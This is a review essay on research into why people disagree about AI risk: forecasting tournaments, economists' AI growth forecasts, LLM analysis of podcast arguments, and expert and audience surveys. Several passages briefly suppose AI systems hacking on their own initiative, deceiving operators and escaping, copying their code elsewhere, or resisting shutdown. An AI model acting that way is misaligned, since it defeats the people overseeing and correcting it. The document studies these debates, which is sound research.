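By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score 38 of the short-range questions from the original tournament. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, so neither group can cite a better record as a reason to trust its views on extinction. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but OpenAI's model reached that standard in July 2025. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* says that questions resolving in 2030 will help show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about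 long-term risk.

The question about the three dangerous abilities also runs until the end of 2030. For a positive answer, an evaluator has to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, either in real conditions or in tests that closely imitate them, so a single alarming incident would not be enough. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that a model built to run on specialised hardware would need a team of human engineers to meet one of the criteria.

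In other ways the criteria may be too easy to meet. One sceptic in the study noted that models could meet them while barely having the three abilities and without harming anyone. The same sceptic expected a positive answer to make people work harder on alignment and safeguards. A finding that only just met the criteria might therefore worry the sceptics less than their forecasts suggest.

FRI also asked whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking on its own initiative. A single incident could settle this question. The median sceptic gave such an incident a 5% chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 30%. If it happened, they would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and 30% respectively, still a 150-fold difference.

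FRI does not appear to have published new forecasts from the eleven sceptics, so there is no good evidence of whether any of them has become more worried since 2023. FRI asked the sceptics how likely it was that the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk from AI at 5% or more in 2030. They gave that a 5% chance and said their own estimates would rise tenfold if it happened.

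## What economists disagree about when they forecast AI's effects

Economists' and AI researchers' estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The forecasters might expect very different AI, or they might expect similar AI and disagree about its effects on the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham reviewed the published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger, Kuusela and colleagues quote him in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), but reach the opposite conclusion from a survey.

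### Rival models of growth

Daron Acemoglu of MIT is at the low end, expecting AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years. He separates easy tasks, where anyone can tell whether the work is right, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. He thinks AI will learn the easy tasks but affect only about 5% of output, because displaced workers will move into hard tasks where AI helps little. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia thinks tasks vary continuously in difficulty and AI will keep learning harder ones, and some of his scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. AI Frontiers calls this a 25-fold difference, but that figure compares an annual rate with a ten-year total, and the difference in annual rates is more than 200-fold.

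Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complains that some economists effectively assume AI will get no better. He cites Acemoglu, as well as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who expect AI to add about one percentage point to annual growth. He knows of only two concrete economic forecasts that assume AGI. In one, Korinek and Donghyun Suh have output tripling in 15 years, or growing about 7.6% a year. The other comes from GATE, an Epoch AI model that the founders of Mechanize helped to build. It has AI automating all work by 2034, when world output is ten times as large, which would take average growth of about 29% a year from 2025. Acemoglu could accept every equation in GATE and still expect almost no extra growth, because he doesn't expect that much automation.

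Other forecasts differ for economic reasons. Goldman Sachs and the OECD both accept that AI does useful work, but Goldman Sachs expects it to add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth and the OECD expects about 0.5. The OECD's economists expect licensing, liability and regulation to hold AI back, and spending to shift toward sectors such as health care and education, where productivity rises slowly. Goldman Sachs expects profits to attract enough investment to overcome the obstacles.

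Economists also dispute whether AI can automate research, a question that mixes the two kinds of disagreement. If it can't, AI may do what electricity did and make everyone permanently richer while growth eventually returns to its old rate. If it can, the feedback that might produce a software intelligence explosion could also keep economic growth accelerating. Whether it does depends partly on what AI can do and partly on the returns to research.

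### The survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questions took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those who didn't. Reweighting the economists' answers for experience and location made little difference. The researchers invited every living Nobel laureate in economics, but only two of the 69 economists came from their list of well-known economists.

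Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as a human.

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotic taxis can drive anywhere people can.
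- **Rapid:** AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They then forecast the economy twice, once based on their own beliefs about AI and once assuming each scenario in turn. The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth in American GDP.

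| Group and period | Own beliefs | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Economists, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| AI experts, 2045–49 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |

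Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects growth slightly below the average for 1951 to 1973. Other changes would be larger. By 2050 the share of adults working or looking for work would fall to 55%, compared with 58.3% when the economists don't assume this scenario and about 62% today. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth instead of 75%. The economists most often attributed the small rise in growth to slow adoption, followed by an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

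These figures allow a simple version of the test in which people assume that a particular AI exists and then compare forecasts. Based on their own beliefs about AI, the middle half of the economists forecast growth of between 2.0% and 3.0% for 2025–29. Assuming the rapid scenario, the middle half forecast between 2.9% and 4.5%. The second range is wider in percentage points, though the ratio of its top to its bottom is about the same. If the economists had disagreed mainly about AI progress, assuming the same scenario should have narrowed the range.

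### Splitting the variance

To measure this more exactly, Karger and colleagues pooled everyone's forecasts into one distribution and split its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts. An invented example with two forecasters, E and F, shows how the split works.

E gives rapid AI a 60% chance, and expects growth of 6% if it comes and 2% if it doesn't. F gives it a 20% chance and expects growth of 2% either way. Each of these growth forecasts has a standard deviation of one percentage point, because recessions and other surprises happen with or without rapid AI.

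The average chance of rapid AI is 40%. To find the average growth forecast for a world with rapid AI, E counts three times as much as F, having given that world three times the probability:

Rapid: 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 2% = 5%

Not rapid: 2%, since both say 2%

The four parts of the variance are then as follows.

| Source of variance | Calculation | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1² | 1.00 | 23% |
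| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.4 × (0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 3²) | 1.20 | 28% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | (5 − 2)² × average of 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.8 | 1.80 | 41% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | (5 − 2)² × 0.2² | 0.36 | 8% |

In the second row, E's 6% is one point from the average of 5%, and F's 2% is three points from it. In the last row, each person's probability is 0.2 from the average of 40%.

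Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement. The others measure uncertainty that E and F would still have if their beliefs were identical. Of the 1.56 units of disagreement, 1.20 (77%) concern what rapid AI would do to growth, and the other 23% concern whether rapid AI will come.

### What the economists disagreed about

Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios and compared them with the rapid scenario. Their results for GDP growth are below, as shares of the total variance.

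| Group and year | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| AI experts, 2030 | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| AI experts, 2050 | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 83.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
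| Superforecasters, 2050 | 78.3% | 18.2% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| General public, 2030 | 75.5% | 17.5% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| General public, 2050 | 66.4% | 29.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |

Disagreement between economists about AI progress explains only 0.3% of the variance in their forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about growth within a given scenario explains 16.1%. So about 98% of their disagreement is about how much growth each scenario would bring. The last two columns add up to about 5%, but nearly all of that is each economist's own doubt about which scenario will happen.

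The pattern is the same for unemployment, household income, wealth inequality and the share of adults in the labour force. Disagreement about the scenario accounts for less than 1% of the variance in every group. The AI experts' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050 are the most divided, and disagreement within a scenario accounts for 61.7% of the variance.

The contrast looks sharper than it is, for several reasons. The last column depends on the product of how much people's probabilities differ and the square of the difference in growth between the scenarios. The published figures imply that the economists' average growth forecast for 2030 is only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two. Because that difference is small, they could disagree a good deal about AI progress without disagreeing much about growth. If the difference were about seven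 points and nothing else changed, disagreement about AI progress would matter as much as disagreement about its effects.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a chance of 17% or less and another quarter gave it 60% or more, but the table counts disagreement over slow versus moderate progress as disagreement within a scenario. The effect is probably small, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. Even if the economists' views on the scenarios' relative chances had a standard deviation of 30 points, separating the scenarios would move only about 1.5 of the 16.1 percentage points.

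Economists would give different growth forecasts even if they ignored AI, so not all 16.1 points can be attributed to disagreement about its effects. About 10.5 of them come from the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists might differ because of immigration, trade or government debt. The other 5.6 points come from the rapid scenario. That is a large share for a scenario with a 14% chance, and it is better evidence that economists disagree about what very capable AI would do.

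### How both conclusions can be right

Cunningham compared forecasters who had each chosen their own assumptions about AI, which ranged from a technology that stops improving to one that replaces all human work. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same descriptions of AI and recruited few people with extreme views. The median AI expert in their survey expected growth of 5.3% in 2045–49 even in the rapid scenario, and no group's median came near 30%. Disagreement about AI could easily explain most of the difference between Acemoglu's forecast and GATE's, but very little of the difference between the forecasts of two economists in the survey.

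The rapid scenario may also fall short of what the boldest forecasters expect. It describes a minimum level of ability in 2030, so one participant might imagine AI that barely reaches it, while another imagines AI far beyond it. The problem is worse for 2050, because participants who accept the same AI in 2030 can imagine very different progress over the next twenty years, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about economics. This may partly explain why the AI experts' disagreement within a scenario more than doubles between the two dates.

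Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have pictured different AI under the same label, but think this had a limited effect. Participants whose written explanations departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. This answer is reasonable for 2030 but doesn't address the twenty years that follow.

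Still, different assumptions about AI don't fully explain the disagreement. The economists' rapid-progress scenario, in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work at no greater cost, is close to the assumption in explosive growth models. Erdil and Besiroglu, two of Mechanize's founders, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. The economists' median 80% range for growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress is 1% to 7%. The forecasts cover different periods, but the two sides very likely disagree about the economics.

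Bottlenecks are one likely source of the difference. Many of the economists thought that power plants, data centres and factories would take too long to build for growth to explode. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that adding obstacles to the GATE model, such as labour frictions and nervous investors, slowed growth less than its researchers had expected. They conclude that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu assume AI that can do most of the mental work people now do and still debate whether growth would explode, which suggests that the economics is unsettled.

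The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, provides more direct evidence. In February 2026, it put a shorter version of the questions to other economists and to computer scientists. The median computer scientist gave the rapid scenario a 15% chance, slightly less than the median economist's 20%. But the computer scientists expected growth of 5% a year by 2030 if that scenario occurred, while the economists expected 3%.

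The panel's economists also gave rapid AI progress a higher median probability than those in the main survey did (20% against 10%), but both groups' median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5%. This is what one would expect if economists can become more confident about AI progress without raising their growth forecasts much. It isn't a clean test, though, because the groups were made up of different people and many of those in the main survey had answered a few months earlier. Cunningham found something similar on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecasts have AI advancing rapidly and economic variables staying fairly flat. He notes that some forecasters may still expect dramatic effects, which medians like these wouldn't show.

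Cunningham therefore seems right about why the published forecasts differ so much, and Karger and colleagues seem right about the economists they surveyed. But Cunningham goes too far in claiming that the disagreement is not about economics, since people who assume the same AI capabilities still expect quite different growth.

### From growth to catastrophe

Karger and colleagues asked about growth, jobs and wealth, not the probability of extinction, so their result applies to the engineering explanation only by analogy. It shows that people can accept the same description of an AI system and still disagree about its consequences, as the sceptics and worried experts did in the same institute's 2023 study of AI risk.

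The analogy could fail in either direction. Slow adoption of AI in hospitals and schools holds down GDP but, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, might not delay a catastrophe. Whether rapid AI arrives could also matter more for catastrophe than for growth. The economists expect it to add about a percentage point to growth, but a worried researcher might think it raises the risk of extinction from almost nothing to 30%. With a difference that large, even a modest disagreement about whether such AI will come would produce a large disagreement about the risk.

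Disagreement about effects doesn't have to be philosophical either. Whether medical regulators will approve AI systems quickly, or whether displaced clerks will find other work, are factual questions unrelated to chips. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether wage gaps between occupations narrow, whether adoption spreads in heavily regulated industries, and whether patents per dollar of research start to rise. In May 2026 it judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics, but warned that the optimists' predictions were mostly about later years.

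Premises play some part. Some of the economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. That reasoning assumes that past economies are the right reference class for one where machines can do most of the work. Karger and colleagues think the economists' explanations reflect their general views of how economies absorb technology more than the scenario they were considering. They also admit that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts toward it. But governments publish growth figures every quarter, so an economist who has chosen the wrong reference class will have many chances to notice.

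## What surveys and recorded interviews show about the reasons people give

Forecasts show what people expect but not why, so researchers also study the reasons people give. Since 2018, guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including leading AI researchers, executives and critics, have explained their views on AI in interviews of two to three hours. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the guests' arguments from nearly 500 episodes and find where opposing arguments conflict. Surveys of AI experts and of a lecture audience add a third possible explanation of the disagreement, that many people doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments for it.

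### Five types of premise

Koçak and colleagues treat an argument as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion. They count any statement that supports the conclusion as a premise, including an ordinary fact, so their use of the word is much broader than in the premises explanation. They distinguish five types of premise.

| Type | What it states | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a term means or covers | Controlling superintelligence for ever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine |
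| Factual | What is or was the case | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | What leads to what | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages from other AIs |
| Evaluative | What is good, bad or required | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof |

DeepSeek and Claude extracted the chains of reasoning from summaries of what each guest had said, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final choice. The models also supplied premises that speakers had left unstated. For instance, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument depends on the premise that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, which he never stated. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise.

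The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and dropped 40 pairs in which both came from the same person, which left 9,182. The models counted a pair as a disagreement only if nobody could consistently hold both conclusions, and 7,526 pairs met that test.

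The models then searched for divergences, meaning incompatible claims about the same point. A root divergence is one that doesn't depend on any other. For example, two people might disagree about whether anyone will have time to test AI only because they disagree about whether it will arrive suddenly. In that case, only the disagreement about sudden arrival is a root. The next table compares how often each type of premise appears in the arguments with how often it is a root of the disagreement.

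| Type | Share of all premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Forecasts make up about a tenth of what the guests said but a quarter of what divides them, while facts are common in the arguments but much less often the source of the conflict. If conflicts fell on premises at random, the two columns would match. The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they are far from independent. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this and still found too many causal and forecast divergences to attribute to chance.

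The low share for evaluative premises counts against the idea that optimists and pessimists mainly want different things. The models were able to detect conflicts of value, since evaluative premises made up about 30% of the roots when guests argued about AI companions. Purely moral conflicts over existential risk may be rarer than the 11.1% figure suggests, because the evaluative category includes rules of evidence such as the one about extraordinary claims. The low share is weaker evidence about how much risk people would accept, because arguments about whether the danger is real seldom reach that question. Two people can both abhor extinction and still disagree over whether curing most diseases would justify a 1% chance of it.

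Within a topic, optimists and pessimists also used much the same mix of premise types. Across all the AI topics in the interviews, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47. One might expect larger differences if pessimists trusted long theoretical arguments and optimists trusted plain facts, though five broad categories could easily hide a difference in style.

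### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI effectively zero, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, according to Field. LeCun's conclusion on the podcast was that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and that developers can manage them by building AI gradually and adding countermeasures. Yampolskiy's was that controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run, like building a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven divergences between the two arguments, including three roots:

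- whether AI will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace (forecast)
- whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage became permanent (causal)
- whether the history of countermeasures is a guide to a risk that allows no second chance (factual)

They classed the other four, such as whether developers can build in reliable guardrails, as consequences of the first.

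Koçak and colleagues describe the roots of the disagreement as three specific, researchable questions. That seems right for the first two, although only the first is narrowly about engineering. On the third, Yampolskiy's argument implies that the history, even if accurate, doesn't apply to a disaster from which nobody recovers. This is a disagreement about the reference class, so it belongs to the premises explanation even though the models coded it as factual.

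The disagreement about speed also seems less fundamental than the models' answers suggest. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require software with no bugs for a hundred years or more, and that a system that can modify itself could store parts of its code elsewhere. Both objections would remain even if AI developed as slowly as LeCun expects, so agreement about speed would probably leave much of the dispute unresolved, including some of the four divergences attributed to speed in those answers.

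Other pairs may contain similar mistakes. In the debate over existential risk, the two models that worked independently both matched the final decision about what was a root in 72.5% of cases. Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments and accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, but they compared the chains with machine-written summaries, not with the interviews. The percentages depend on the divergences, and Koçak and colleagues don't report a similar human check of those.

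### Engineering claims and general views

The causal category's 40.1% share doesn't favour either explanation, because the category includes claims that support each. One guest might say that AI can't improve itself overnight because data centres take years to build, which is an engineering claim. Another might say that complex systems tend to escape the people who run them, which someone could believe without knowing anything about AI.

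Koçak and colleagues find the same difficulty in a comparison of Yudkowsky with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen called the arguments for existential risk untestable and self-contradictory, while Yudkowsky described how an AI might deceive its operators and escape. The models coded one root of the disagreement as factual and the other as causal, but Koçak and colleagues consider the roots "epistemological as much as causal", because the two men disagree partly about what counts as evidence. They acknowledge that their five types don't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what justifies a belief. That distinction is needed to decide between the engineering and premises explanations.

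In a second, more helpful analysis, Koçak and colleagues had the models group arguments that relied on the same causal mechanism, then sorted the mechanisms under five questions. The table shows the number of arguments under each question.

| Question | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge? | 21 | 35 | 26% |
| Can people engineer AI's motives and keep it under control? | 29 | 35 | 30% |
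| Is the danger human misuse or AI acting on its own? | 12 | 16 | 13% |
| Will AI protect humanity or succeed it? | 20 | 16 | 17% |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 19 | 13 | 15% |

Only the question about speed is an engineering question in the narrow sense, and it accounts for about a quarter of the arguments. Just two of the 21 optimistic arguments about speed depend mainly on how long it takes to build computing infrastructure, and the most common pessimistic one is that technology in general grows faster than human wisdom. The question about precaution, which includes disputes over standards of evidence, fits the premises explanation best and accounts for 15%. Neither explanation covers most of the remaining arguments, which concern what AI systems would want, whether people could control them and what people would do with them. However, the counts measure only what guests talked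 about, and the argument someone makes most often may not be the one that convinced them.

Koçak and colleagues summarise the debate as a contrast between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artifact whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour. Some argue that AI won't seek power, because humans got that drive from evolution and nobody needs to build it into a machine. Pessimists tend to see AI as a process whose abilities and failures nobody can fully foresee. Researchers can test part of this by checking whether trained systems acquire drives that nobody designed. But how people interpret the results may also depend on their general views about how well makers understand what they make.

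In the abstract of a December 2025 version of *Why They Disagree*, Koçak and colleagues went further and described the disagreements over extinction and over jobs as differing views of how bounded human rationality is, meaning how much people's limited foresight and reasoning restrict them. That would favour the premises explanation, since people form views about human foresight long before they think about AI. The September 2026 version omits this conclusion from the abstract and mentions it only in passing in the discussion. The conclusion was an interpretation of the arguments, and the models had not measured it. Someone who doubts human foresight could also take either side, doubting that engineers can control AI or doubting the people who predict a catastrophe, much as Narayanan and Kapoor distrust detailed forecasts of the distant future.

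All of this evidence comes from what guests were willing to say publicly on one podcast, whose host chose them. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about the private reasoning behind anyone's opinion. People often don't know what first persuaded them, and they can learn good arguments for a view they already hold.

### Tools and agents

In a 2025 survey, Field asked AI experts about their beliefs and measured how well they knew the ideas behind worries about AI risk. Most of the 1,090 people invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

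Experts who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field calls this view "AI as controllable tool". People with the opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", worry about catastrophe and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The contrast between these views resembles the one between design and emergence in the podcast interviews.

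The survey is weaker evidence that experts divide into two camps. Field's correlations between the statements show that certain beliefs go together, but many experts could still hold views between the extremes. The average answers on whether AI will be a mere tool and whether people overstate the risk were close to the middle of the scale. Some experts also held parts of both views. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

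Field relates these results to a distinction drawn by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take what Steinhardt calls the engineering approach start with existing systems and their problems. People who take the philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use unrealistic thought experiments. Both approaches are ways of reasoning, so a conflict between them would support the premises explanation, even though one is called engineering. None of Field's nine statements covered how participants reason, but some of their written comments touched on it. After reading a passage in the survey, one participant complained that its author had naively extended a graph, and that the same logic applied to Moore's law would eventually produce transistors smaller than the Planck length.

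### Doubts about scaling

If disagreement about scaling caused most of the disagreement about risk, people who doubt that present methods can produce AGI should be less worried. The earlier survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) found that most researchers doubt scaling will be enough, but that finding alone can't show whether the doubters were also the least worried, because that requires both opinions from the same people. Field asked for both, and the table gives the average answers, with 5 meaning strong agreement.

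| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The differences between the groups fit the engineering explanation, since the safety researchers expect the most from existing methods and are by far the most worried. But all nine of their survey averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field ran the project, so they probably had much in common besides their view of scaling.

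Only 27% of all participants agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, while 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least half must therefore have thought researchers should be concerned without agreeing that existing methods can produce AGI. The statement about existing methods was not among the five that Field found most strongly correlated. Like Byrnes, many experts evidently doubt scaling but still have some concern. However, agreeing that researchers should be concerned is a much weaker claim than giving a high probability of extinction. One participant wrote that the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk is that the people warning of it are talking only about large language models.

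### Whether unfamiliarity explains the doubt

Many of the experts in Field's survey didn't know instrumental convergence, one of the ideas behind the worry about catastrophic risks. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Participants who knew it better were less likely to agree that people overstate these risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

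Field found a larger difference for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the participants familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, in which case reading the research could change sceptics' minds.

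But a correlation can't show what causes what. Learning the arguments may make people worried, worried people may seek out the arguments, or AI safety jobs may attract people who are already worried and who then learn the vocabulary at work. The few safety researchers could account for part of the difference over the off switch. Their average answer on that statement was 1.29, so if there were seven of them, none agreed. If all seven were also among the 20 to 25 participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, a little over 20% of the others in that group agreed, and leaving the safety researchers out reduces the difference from 26 percentage points to less than 20.

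Field also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing the cause. Each participant read one of four passages chosen at random. Three contained warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article on AI that didn't mention AGI. The passages had no clear effect on participants' beliefs. This is weak evidence against the idea that experts are sceptical only because they haven't heard the arguments, since the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each passage.

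*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a longer exposure to the arguments. In March 2026, Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the case from his book with Yudkowsky to an audience at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing may understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

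| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most, while eight of the ten experts kept theirs and the other two lowered them. Newcomers, at least, seem to respond to the arguments. Before the event, people who knew little gave about the same estimates as people who knew a lot, whereas among Field's experts unfamiliarity had gone with low concern. Hearing the same discussion left the less familiar people with higher estimates than the more familiar ones.

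The audience was unusual because people had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median estimate was between 40% and 60%. The median was 5% among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey, though that question didn't assume that companies proceed unimpeded. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The two also asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might have decided that they hadn't known much before, which would produce the same pattern even if knowledge made no difference.

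Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the low estimates from researchers who have never looked into the subject. It can't explain why people who know the arguments well still disagree, as the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study did. Newcomers might also have moved the other way if the speaker had been a founder of Mechanize. A better experiment would randomly assign newcomers to hear one side, both sides or neither, and survey them again several months later. If those who heard both sides ended up as far apart as the experts, teaching people the arguments would not be enough to make them agree.
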